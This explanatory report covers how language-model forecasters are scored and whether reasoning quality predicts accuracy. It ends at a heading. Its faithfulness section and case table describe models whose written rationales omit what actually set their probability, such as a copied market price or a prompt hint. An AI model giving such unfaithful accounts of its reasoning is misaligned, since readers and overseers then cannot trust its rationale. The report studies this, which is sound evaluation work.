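# Reasoning quality and forecast accuracy in language-model forecasters

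## How language models forecast and how their forecasts are scored

Language-model forecasting uses large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate how likely future events are. A model receives a question whose answer nobody knows yet and returns a probability, usually with a written justification. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), one of the earliest tests of this ability was ForecastQA, a 2021 collection of 10,392 multiple-choice questions on which language models at the time did far worse than people. By 2026, hundreds of automated forecasters, or bots, were competing in public tournaments, some of them against professional human forecasters.

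### From question to probability

In early 2026, Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for bots, asked whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15. The question came with resolution criteria, the exact conditions for counting the answer as yes.

Metaculus's in-house bots all handle such a question in the same way. A program gathers and summarizes recent news, then puts the question, background, resolution criteria, summary and current date into one prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of a professional forecaster interviewing for a job. Before answering, the model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world mostly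 changes slowly. The model must end its answer with a probability. Once the company files or the deadline passes, Metaculus resolves the question and scores the probability.

Forecasting systems differ in how much research they do. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 tournament. According to its maker, it runs several research processes in parallel and combines the results of multiple runs. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, a single search agent collects the sources and every model gets the same ones, so differences in scores cannot come from better searching.

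A model can produce two texts when it forecasts. The reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, is the step-by-step text it writes before answering, in which it may consider a probability and then reject it. The rationale is the written justification it submits with its probability for others to read. On the Metaculus prompt, a reasoning model writes a trace and then a rationale with its scenarios, while a model without a separate thinking stage can reason only in the rationale. The set-up does not ensure that the rationale mentions whatever changed the probability in the trace. Only the reported probability, *p*, counts in the tournament.

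### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Write the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score on one question is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster's Brier score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% on every question scores 0.25. A bot that gave the OpenAI filing a 20% chance would score 0.04 if the question resolved no and 0.64 if it resolved yes.

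Squaring the error makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the information available at forecast time supports a probability *q* of 0.6. A forecaster who reports 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens, which it does six times in ten, and 0.36 if it does not. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Rounding up to certainty gives 0 six times in ten and 1 the other four, an expected score of 0.40. Milder exaggeration costs less: a report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.33. In general,

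expected score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and the forecaster controls only the first term, which disappears when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The plain, unsquared error lacks it. With *q* at 0.6, an honest report has an expected absolute error of 0.48 and a report of 1.0 has one of 0.40, so the rule would reward bluster. The second term, *q*(1 − *q*), is there even for a forecaster who finds exactly the right probability, because chance still decides how the event turns out (outcome noise).

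Some benchmarks instead report accuracy, the share of questions on which the outcome rated most likely came true. Accuracy treats forecasts of 51% and 99% the same, and it can rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models. When both could search the news, GPT-5.5 picked the right outcome more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (57.7% against 56.4% of the time) but had the worse Brier score (0.564 against 0.554). These Brier scores can't be compared with scores on yes/no questions, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, because they use a version for questions with several possible answers, which adds up the squared errors over all the options and can reach 2.

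### Calibration and Murphy's decomposition

A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. To check this, an evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, often ten percentage points wide, and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred. Expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between the two, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. For example, if a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 50 events, of which 35 happen, and a 30% chance to each of another 50, of which 15 happen, the gaps are 10 points and zero, and the expected calibration error is 0.05.

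Calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything. A forecaster who has learned only that half of all questions resolve yes can say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate this virtue from the more useful one, by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is a penalty equal to the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across groups of equal forecasts. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, and it rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. If a share *b* of them resolves yes, uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), which is largest when yes and no are equally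 common.

The table applies the formula to three invented forecasters who answer the same 100 questions, 50 of which resolve yes.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% every time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% on fifty questions (45 happen) and 10% on the rest (5 happen) | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Sorts the questions the same way but says 100% and 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

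The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has by far the worst score. Overconfidence worsens the score of the forecaster who claims certainty by only 0.01.

Real models show the same pattern. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, splits the Brier scores of five agents on 1,417 questions into what it calls calibration and refinement. Its figures fit Murphy's formula with an uncertainty term of about 0.20. An agent built on Grok 4.20 Beta was better calibrated than one built on GPT-5.4, with a calibration penalty of 0.003 against 0.010, but its Brier score was worse (0.165 against 0.152) because it was worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. FutureSearch's own agent had the best score, 0.119, and nearly all of its advantage over the Grok agent also came from refinement.

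### Live tests, past questions and leakage

A live test asks about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in advance. Metaculus runs tests this way and hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots cannot copy them. The leaderboard ForecastBench is also a live test. According to the research group Epoch AI, its questions come partly from prediction platforms and partly from databases of economic, financial and conflict statistics. Live tests are slow because forecasts cannot be scored until the questions resolve. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports that the Good Judgment Project, the best-known tournament for human forecasters, resolved about 500 questions in four years.

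A model can also be tested on questions that have already resolved, if it sees only what a forecaster could have read at the time. FutureSearch's current benchmark does this with 2,386 questions and a frozen copy of the web, and grading a full run takes hours. Ye and colleagues use 18.8 million dated news articles and let a model forecast the same question at successive past dates, using only the articles published by each date. Such tests work for horizons of weeks or months. They don't work for ten-year questions, because one with a known answer would have to start ten years ago, and every current model was trained on data from those years.

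Even over short horizons, these tests are open to leakage, in which a model gets information about the outcome it is supposed to forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. One is that the choice of questions can give the answer away. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that gets this question in 2025 and knows the answer is already settled can infer that it must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had this kind of flaw.

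Search can also leak information from after the forecast date. Web pages can change while their listed dates stay the same, and search engines rank old pages using present-day knowledge. For example, a search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returns pages about American electoral politics, though the date had no such association until the events of 2021. Official training cutoffs are also inexact. When asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of one, but it gave the date once the prompt stated a later cutoff. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing the visit in October.

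Even a little leakage matters when scores are close. A review of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026*, describes a system that scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, just ahead of expert humans at 0.111. The system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of its search results, and the review does not treat the score as proof that the system matches expert humans.

Evaluators can check for leakage after the fact, as FutureSearch did for Claude Opus 5. The model's training ran to May 2026, overlapping the dates on which its questions were set. It failed all five recall questions about notable events of that month. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, and its lead did not grow on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. These results are good evidence that it had not memorised outcomes. FutureSearch concedes, however, that fresher knowledge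 of the news could still help a model choose better searches.

### The market price as a baseline

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. An average of 0.10 would be excellent on close elections but poor on foregone conclusions. Researchers therefore compare models with prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a yes contract costs 0.80, the market's implied probability is 80%, and Yang and colleagues score that price as another forecaster's prediction. Markets are a demanding standard. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though with systematic bias in some high-stakes areas.

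A model's score on market questions depends heavily on whether it sees the market price, and on ForecastBench it usually does. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) measured the effect in *The Copier Line*, using the benchmark's scale, where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A program that copied the price would have scored 70.9, so a respectable score on these questions can reflect very little forecasting. Ye and colleagues withhold prices from their models, which prevents copying but gives the market an advantage in the comparison, since traders may know things that aren't in the news archive.

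### How good the best models are

At the end of 2026 the best systems forecast about as well as expert humans but have not clearly beaten the markets. Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, reported that in the latest Metaculus season a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale. That gap is well within chance (p = 0.935), and it had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according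 to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed it among its own caveats. It does not apply to the Metaculus result, because the professionals there answered the same new questions as the bots. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown and that none did demonstrably better, after correction for multiple tests. All 12 models of Ye and colleagues also trailed the market, the best by 0.546 to 0.498. These were general-purpose models, however, and Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts the specialised systems at the top of the leaderboards about six months ahead of them.

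### The unscored rationale

Every measure described so far needs only the reported probability and the outcome. Metaculus's prompt requires a rationale, but it is not used in the tournament score. Prophet Arena logs a short rationale with each forecast for later analysis but computes its scores from the probabilities alone. FutureSearch charts which styles of strategic thinking are prominent in its agents' rationales, but separately from the Brier scores. A carefully argued forecast therefore gets the same score as a carelessly argued one if their probabilities are the same. Before the event, however, there is no outcome to score, and the rationale is often all a reader has for judging the forecast. That reader needs to know whether the quality of the rationale indicates how far to trust the probability.

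## Why sound reasoning and a good score can separate

Calling a forecast well reasoned can mean any of four things. Reasoning quality is how well the rationale selects, weighs and combines evidence. Reasoning-to-prediction alignment, or alignment for short, is how well the reported probability follows from the rationale. Faithfulness is whether the rationale reflects what produced the probability. Consistency is whether a forecaster's probabilities on related questions fit together.

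### Four properties of a well-reasoned forecast

A judge can assess reasoning quality and alignment by reading a single forecast. Yang and colleagues score them on separate scales in Prophet Arena. A forecast gets full marks for alignment if every probability is "mathematically derivable" from the evidence and its weights, so probabilities correctly derived from badly chosen weights could still get full marks.

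Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a wrong answer suggested in the prompt changed a model's answer but left no sign in its written reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues removed news articles from a forecasting model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases the removal moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning trace changed no more than it would have by chance. Checking consistency requires at least two forecasts.

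A forecast can have any one of these properties and lack another. The cases below are invented, and most are about whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15.

| Has | Lacks | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning quality | Alignment | The rationale weighs the company's preparations against the short time left and supports about 20%, but the model reports 45%. |
| Reasoning quality | Faithfulness | The model copies a market price of 20% from its prompt, then writes a careful argument for 20% that never mentions the price. |
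| Reasoning quality | Consistency | In separate runs, careful rationales lead to 20% for a filing before March 15 and 15% for one before June 30, although any filing that meets the earlier deadline also meets the later one. |
| Alignment | Faithfulness | The wording of the question pushes the model to 70%, and it then lists news items that would justify 70%. |
| Alignment | Consistency | One rationale supports a 60% chance that the Democrats win a presidential election, another supports 60% for the Republicans, and the model reports both numbers. |
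| Faithfulness | Consistency | Each election forecast really does depend on the poll that the model cites, but the model finds a different poll for each party and gives both 60%. |

A forecaster can also be consistent without reasoning at all. If a bot answers 50% to every yes/no question, its probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%, as they should.

### How misalignment can improve a forecast

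Three probabilities are enough to show how these properties bear on the score: the reported probability *p*, the text-implied probability *r*, which a careful reader would infer from the rationale with the reported number hidden, and the best available probability *q*, which the information at forecast time supports. Of the two terms in the expected Brier score, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), only the first is avoidable. The gap between *p* and *q* is the gap between the number and the text plus the gap between the text and the evidence, or (*p* − *r*) + (*r* − *q*). Squaring it gives

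(*p* − *q*)² = (*p* − *r*)² + (*r* − *q*)² + 2(*p* − *r*)(*r* − *q*)

The term (*p* − *r*)² measures misalignment, and (*r* − *q*)² measures the error in the argument. The last term, the interaction, is negative when the reported number departs from the argument toward *q*, so one error offsets the other.

Suppose the evidence supports 0.6 but the rationale overstates the case and reads like 0.8.

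| Reported *p* | Misalignment | Error in the argument | Interaction | Avoidable loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0 | 0.24 |

The perfectly aligned report of 0.8 scores 0.04 above the minimum, while the misaligned report of 0.7 scores only 0.01 above it. Alignment is therefore not sufficient for accuracy. It isn't necessary either, since the best report, 0.6, is even further than 0.7 from the aligned value of 0.8.

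A misaligned report beats the aligned one only if it lies between *r* and 2*q* − *r*, the point equally far from *q* on the other side. In the example, that range is 0.4 to 0.8. The range shrinks as the argument improves, so alignment matters most for a forecaster whose arguments are already good. If *r* is 0.62 and *q* is 0.6, only reports between 0.58 and 0.62 do better than the aligned one, and they improve the score by at most 0.0004. Compared with the aligned report, a report 0.1 lower worsens the score by 0.006, and one 0.1 higher worsens it by 0.014.

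Over many questions, departing from the text improves the score only if the departures tend to correct the text's errors. If they are unrelated to those errors, the interaction averages out to zero and misalignment only worsens the score. But if a model's arguments regularly overstate the chance of dramatic events, a forecaster can score better by always reporting a slightly lower probability than the text suggests, which is the idea behind recalibration. If the rationale mentions this discount, a careful reader includes it in *r*, and the lower number counts as aligned.

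### Unknown and imprecise probabilities

One objection to this analysis is that nobody can observe *r* or *q*, and neither has to be a single number. A word like "likely" may suggest 60% to one reader and 80% to another. People with the same information can also disagree about what it supports. Yang and colleagues describe a Club World Cup match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal for which all models received the same sources and market prices. GPT-4o gave Madrid a 70% chance and raised its estimate for a draw, citing Madrid's line-up problems and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Madrid 79%, citing the same difficulties but giving more weight to the injury to Al Hilal's top scorer. Each number follows from its rationale, and the market price was between them, at about 74%.

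The objection is right about measurement, but the identity is algebraic and holds for any values of *r* and *q*. The conclusion doesn't depend on exact values either. Suppose readers put *r* anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9 and the evidence supports values of *q* from 0.55 to 0.65. A report of 0.65 is then misaligned for every value of *r* in the readers' range, yet it has a better expected score than any report within that range. Other misaligned reports are harder to judge. A report of 0.55 does better than the aligned one if *r* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.55, but worse if *r* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.65.

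The market price can stand in for *q*, but it has errors too. In Prophet Arena, the market's expected calibration error was 0.069, higher than that of any of the five models Yang and colleagues highlight. An evaluator who treats the price as the true value of *q* counts the market's errors against the models.

An evaluator can test whether departures from the text help by scoring *p* and *r* against the same outcomes, without knowing *q*. The unavoidable term *q*(1 − *q*) is the same for both, so the average difference between their scores estimates how much better or worse the reported numbers are than the text-implied ones.

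This requires someone to estimate *r* without seeing the reported number. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from a human forecasting tournament in which raters saw the rationales but not the forecasts. However, the raters scored usefulness and did not estimate a probability. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a second model extracts a probability from the first model's answer, but that answer already includes the reported number, so the procedure recovers *p* and not *r*.

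Random error in the estimates of *r* biases the results. If a reader's estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured misalignment and the measured error in the argument are each too high by 0.01 on average, and the interaction is too low by 0.02. Misalignment would then seem to correct bad arguments, even if the forecaster always reported exactly what its text implied. Averaging the estimates of several independent readers reduces this bias.

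### Outcome noise and sample size

Even if *r* and *q* were known, chance in the outcomes would hide much of the benefit of a better forecast. Suppose *q* is 0.7 on every question in a set, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while another reports 0.8. The 0.8 forecast scores better by 0.05 when the event happens (0.04 against 0.09) and worse by 0.15 when it doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). The accurate forecaster's expected advantage is therefore 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 per question. The two possible differences are 0.20 apart, so their standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is about nine times the expected advantage.

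The worse forecaster wins on seven questions out of ten and still has the better average after 100 questions about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an evaluator needs

*N* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 660 questions

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that the 5% level and 80% power require. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If the second forecaster reported 0.75, the evaluator would need about 2,600 questions, because halving the error halves the noise but cuts the advantage to a quarter.

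The calculation also assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. If they answered different ones, each would need about 8,600, because chance in how the questions turned out would no longer affect both of them together. Real questions also vary in difficulty. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, had seven models forecast 40 questions from the prediction platform Manifold. Differences between questions explained 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores, and differences between models only 0.5%. In two other sets of questions, the models' share was larger but no more than 7.5%, though seven models are too few to estimate it well.

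*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a rule that doesn't require knowing *q*. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ, the difference between their average scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation from chance of less than δ/√*N*. With 100 questions and forecasts about 0.1 apart, a gap has to exceed 0.02 to be convincing, which is twice the true gap in the example above. The paper's author won a forecasting tournament on the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002.

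Studies of forecasting models often have too few questions to detect differences of this size, so a null result from such a study is weak evidence about whether better reasoning helps. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested whether models forecast better after deliberating with one another, using 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. A sample of that size gives 80% power only for effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger, while the advantage in the worked example is 0.11. When the models had different information, deliberation improved their logarithmic score by 0.022, but the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.047 or more. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared ways of organising teams of models on 94 markets, and the confidence interval for the difference in Brier scores included zero for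 seven of the ten pairs.

Related questions reduce the effective sample further. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) considers blocks of events in which every event has the same outcome. If 660 questions came in such blocks of five, they would provide as much information as 132 independent questions. Real questions are rarely so closely related, but a single election can affect many of them.

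When events share a cause, a sound forecaster can even score worse than a reckless one. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden fair coin decides whether every event in a set has a chance of two-thirds or one-third. A forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed should report one-half each time, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who always reports two-thirds scores 0.22 if the coin lands one way and 0.33 if it lands the other, an average of 0.28. One who always reports one-third gets the same two scores, but for the opposite coin results. In a long contest, one of these two will almost certainly beat the forecaster who reports one-half, though both have worse expected scores. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated tournaments in which some skilled forecasters exaggerate their probabilities. According to Paleka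 and colleagues, this work shows that overconfident bets can improve a contestant's chance of winning even when the outcomes are independent.

The mix of questions also limits how much good reasoning can improve a score. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of a yes and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the 5% questions perfectly but has no insight into the 50% questions averages 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the 5% questions but lowers the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, averaging about 0.10.

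Mistakes in resolving questions also bias scores. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for questions that a search-based system resolved automatically. If 5% of answers are flipped at random, the forecast with the best expected score when *q* is 0.7 is 0.68.

### Single forecasts and long records

Outcome noise also weakens any correlation between the quality of rationales and Brier scores. Averaging over *N* questions divides the variance of the noise by *N* but leaves lasting differences in skill intact. If the average for each forecaster combines skill with independent noise, then

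observed correlation = true correlation × √(skill variance / (skill variance + noise variance / *N*))

Suppose forecasters' true average scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, the noise on one question has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the quality of their reasoning correlates at 0.6 with their skill. With one question per forecaster, the expected correlation between reasoning and score is 0.08. With 100 questions each, it is 0.48, although the relation between reasoning and skill is the same.

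Karvetski and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters over a season. They attribute the gap to outcome noise, but that may not be the only cause. Averaging also removes random error from the rationale scores and brings out lasting traits of the forecaster. For example, someone who works hard may both write better rationales and check the news more often. The higher correlation is useful for choosing a forecaster but can't be applied directly to a single rationale.

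### From better reasoning to better forecasts

The claim that better reasoning makes for better forecasts depends on several premises, and different kinds of evidence test them.

| Premise | Evidence that tests it |
|---|---|
| Rationales that get higher marks really do select and weigh evidence better. | Agreement between judges, and checks that they aren't simply rewarding length or polish |
| Better selection and weighing bring *r* closer to *q*. | Brier scores of text-implied probabilities, and comparisons with market prices |
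| The reported probability stays close to *r* or departs from it towards *q*. | Alignment ratings, and the scores of *p* and *r* on the same outcomes |
| A smaller gap between *p* and *q* shows up as a better Brier score. | Enough independent, correctly resolved questions |
| The written reasoning helps to produce the reported probability. | Experiments that change the evidence or the reasoning and observe the forecast |

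If good knowledge of a subject leads a model to both a good probability and a good rationale, the rationale can help a reader judge how far to trust the forecast, even if the model wrote it afterwards. But a developer who hopes to improve forecasts by improving the written reasoning has to assume that the reasoning produces the probability. Sarfati and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since one of their models reported nearly the same confidence in its answers when they made it skip its reasoning.

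A correlation between rationale ratings and Brier scores tests the first four premises together, so a low correlation doesn't show which of them failed. Some benchmarks therefore measure parts of the reasoning separately. *WorldReasoner* (2026), for example, reports recall of key events and precision of sources alongside the Brier score. Recall and precision help show whether a model found the right evidence, but not whether it weighed that evidence correctly.

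Experiments can also mislead if they change more than the reasoning. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), a model gave higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale first. Most of the events in the test did not happen, so its score got worse. The paper attributes the decline to the higher probabilities, not to worse forecasting. To correct for this, it scores events that happened separately from those that didn't, then averages the two results. But this method favours probabilities suited to a world in which half of all events happen.

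Checking forecasts for consistency requires neither a rationale nor an outcome. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one of the numbers is too high, because the true chances can't add up to more than 100%. The average avoidable loss on the two questions is therefore at least 0.01, as large as the difference that took 660 resolved questions to detect.

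## Scoring how well the number follows from the reasoning

In October 2025, Yang and colleagues published scores for 11 models on Prophet Arena, covering alignment and four other aspects of the models' reasoning. They concluded that alignment is one of two abilities that mainly account for differences in forecasting performance. They also published a Brier score for each model, so readers can check that conclusion against the published scores.

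### How Prophet Arena grades reasoning

Yang and colleagues graded forecasts on 100 events drawn at random from the 1,367 in the Prophet Arena benchmark. Prophet Arena normally asks for a three-sentence rationale, so they used a separate prompt to make each model set out its reasoning in full. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an LLM judge, then scored each forecast from 1 to 5 on its choice of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis of evidence, recognition of uncertainty, and alignment. The judge also received a human expert's assessment of an event outside the set as a guide.

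The rubric's heading for alignment is "Mapping to Final Probabilities".

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 5 | A reader can derive every probability from the stated evidence and weights. |
| 4 | Most probabilities have a good justification, but one or two need more explanation. |
| 3 | Some probabilities clearly follow from the evidence, while others seem somewhat arbitrary. |
| 2 | Most probabilities have little connection to the evidence. |
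| 1 | The numbers are completely arbitrary. |

This scale rewards a visible derivation, which is different from a small gap between the reported probability *p* and the text-implied probability *r*. Suppose a rationale about OpenAI's stock-market filing describes the company's preparations and the short deadline, calls a filing unlikely, and reports 20%. Readers who can't see the number might also say 20%, but the forecast could still get a 3 because it shows no calculation. Another rationale might reach exactly 20% by giving a weight of 0.4 to a scenario with a 35% chance and 0.6 to one with a 10% chance. That forecast could get a 5 even if the model chose the weights to fit the answer. The top score for synthesis also requires explicit numerical weights, so a habit of writing out arithmetic raises both scores.

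### Reasoning scores and Brier scores

The table combines the judge's average scores on the 100 events with the models' Brier scores on all 1,367. The published ranking gives no effort level for one GPT-5 entry, which is listed here as medium.

| Model | Synthesis | Alignment | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.14 | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.69 | 3.66 | 0.187 |
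| o3 | 3.93 | 3.78 | 0.188 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.26 | 3.58 | 0.188 |
| Grok 4 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.39 | 3.92 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.19 | 3.67 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 2.59 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.43 | 2.14 | 0.208 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.37 | 0.219 |

Yang and colleagues observe that models score about equally on sources, evidence and uncertainty but differ widely on synthesis and alignment. They call these two the "primary drivers" of differences in predictive performance, but a wide spread in a score doesn't show that the score is related to accuracy. The correlations below, calculated for this report from the published averages, measure that relationship directly. A negative correlation means higher marks go with better (lower) Brier scores.

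| Dimension | All 11 models | Eight strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | −0.85 | −0.36 |
| Evidence | −0.81 | −0.22 |
| Synthesis | −0.84 | −0.78 |
| Alignment | −0.85 | −0.33 |
| Uncertainty | −0.85 | −0.49 |

Across all 11 models, every dimension, including synthesis and alignment, predicts the Brier score about equally well. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the three weakest models (GPT-4o and the two Llama models) and the other eight, which are the only ones with a separate reasoning stage. Any other difference between the two groups, such as general knowledge, could produce the same pattern.

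Among the eight strongest models, the correlation for alignment is only −0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.84 to 0.49. Without GPT-5 at high effort, it is zero. Alignment may still matter among good models, because their narrower range of scores would by itself weaken the correlation from −0.85 to about −0.45. But alignment scores would be of little help in choosing between two strong models.

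Synthesis correlates more strongly, at −0.78 across the eight models and −0.65 without GPT-5 at high effort. The claim about primary drivers therefore has some support for synthesis and very little for alignment. Even the support for synthesis is fragile, because the sample contains fewer than eight independent cases. OpenAI made the four models with the best Brier scores, and three of those are the same model at different effort levels.

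Pairs of models show how loosely reasoning scores are connected to accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much higher alignment score than Grok 4 (3.92 against 3.48) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.193 against 0.189). Raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to high adds 0.88 points to its synthesis score and 0.39 to its alignment score, but improves its Brier score by only 0.004. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets nearly the same reasoning scores as GPT-5 at minimal effort, yet its Brier score is worse by 0.009. The smaller Brier differences could be due to chance, since the published 95% intervals extend about 0.006 either side of each score.

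Prophet Arena's design also limits how much reasoning can affect the score. Every model is given the market price, and copying it would give a Brier score of 0.187, near the top of the table. Sports account for 76% of the events, which may also narrow the differences between models. On a subset with equal numbers of sports, entertainment, politics and other events, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.029, compared with 0.016 on the sports-heavy set it was drawn from.

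### Averages and individual forecasts

A correlation between model averages can't show whether better alignment improves an individual forecast. A more direct test would compare forecasts on the same event, after subtracting each model's usual alignment and Brier scores from its scores on that event. If better alignment improves forecasts, a model should do better than usual on events where its number follows unusually well from its reasoning.

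The table's reasoning scores and Brier scores also come from different forecasts, the first made with the special prompt and the second with the ordinary one. Switching prompts changed Grok 4's Brier score by 0.019, which is more than the 0.013 range among the eight strongest models. Yang and colleagues consider the prompt's effects insignificant, and they found that rewording the ordinary prompt made little difference either. Still, a change of that size could reorder the ranking that the correlations are meant to explain.

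### How reliable the judge is

To check the judge, human raters scored 170 of the reasoning texts with the same rubric, without seeing the model's name or the judge's scores. Their alignment scores differed from the judge's by 0.37 points on average, which is more than the 0.30 points by which GPT-5 at high effort leads Gemini 2.5 Flash on that dimension. On the other dimensions, the differences between the human raters and the judge were between 0.42 and 0.44.

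The disagreement is therefore larger than the gap between the models, but the gap can still be meaningful. If the judge scores every model half a point too high, comparing two models cancels the error. Averaging also reduces random errors. The reported mean and variance imply a typical disagreement of about 0.65 points on a single text. If those disagreements are independent, the difference between two models' averages over 100 events has a standard error of about 0.09, less than a third of the gap.

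A bias towards particular models would not cancel out. For example, the judge might give extra credit for the layout or vocabulary that one model tends to use. Yang and colleagues report the human check only for all models together. If the 170 texts were spread evenly over the 11 models, each would have about 15, and the standard error of a model's average disagreement would be about 0.17, so a bias of 0.3 towards one model could easily go undetected.

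On every dimension, more than 94% of the human scores were within one point of the judge's, but this is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because scores can be that close by chance. If a human and a judge ignored the text and each chose 3 or 4 by tossing a coin, all their scores would be within one point of each other, and the average difference would be 0.5. The actual scores include some 1s and 2s, so matching them takes more skill than this example suggests. A measure that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would show how far the agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

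Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own forecasts as well as the other models'. It gave itself the lowest synthesis and alignment scores of the eight strongest models, so there is no obvious bias in its own favour, although an independent judge might have scored it even lower. There is more reason to suspect that its scores on the five dimensions reflect a single overall assessment of each text. It gives all five scores in response to one prompt, and the average alignment and uncertainty scores correlate at 0.94 across the 11 models. Models that are good at one may really be good at the other, but using a separate judge for each dimension would test this better.

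### Hiding the number

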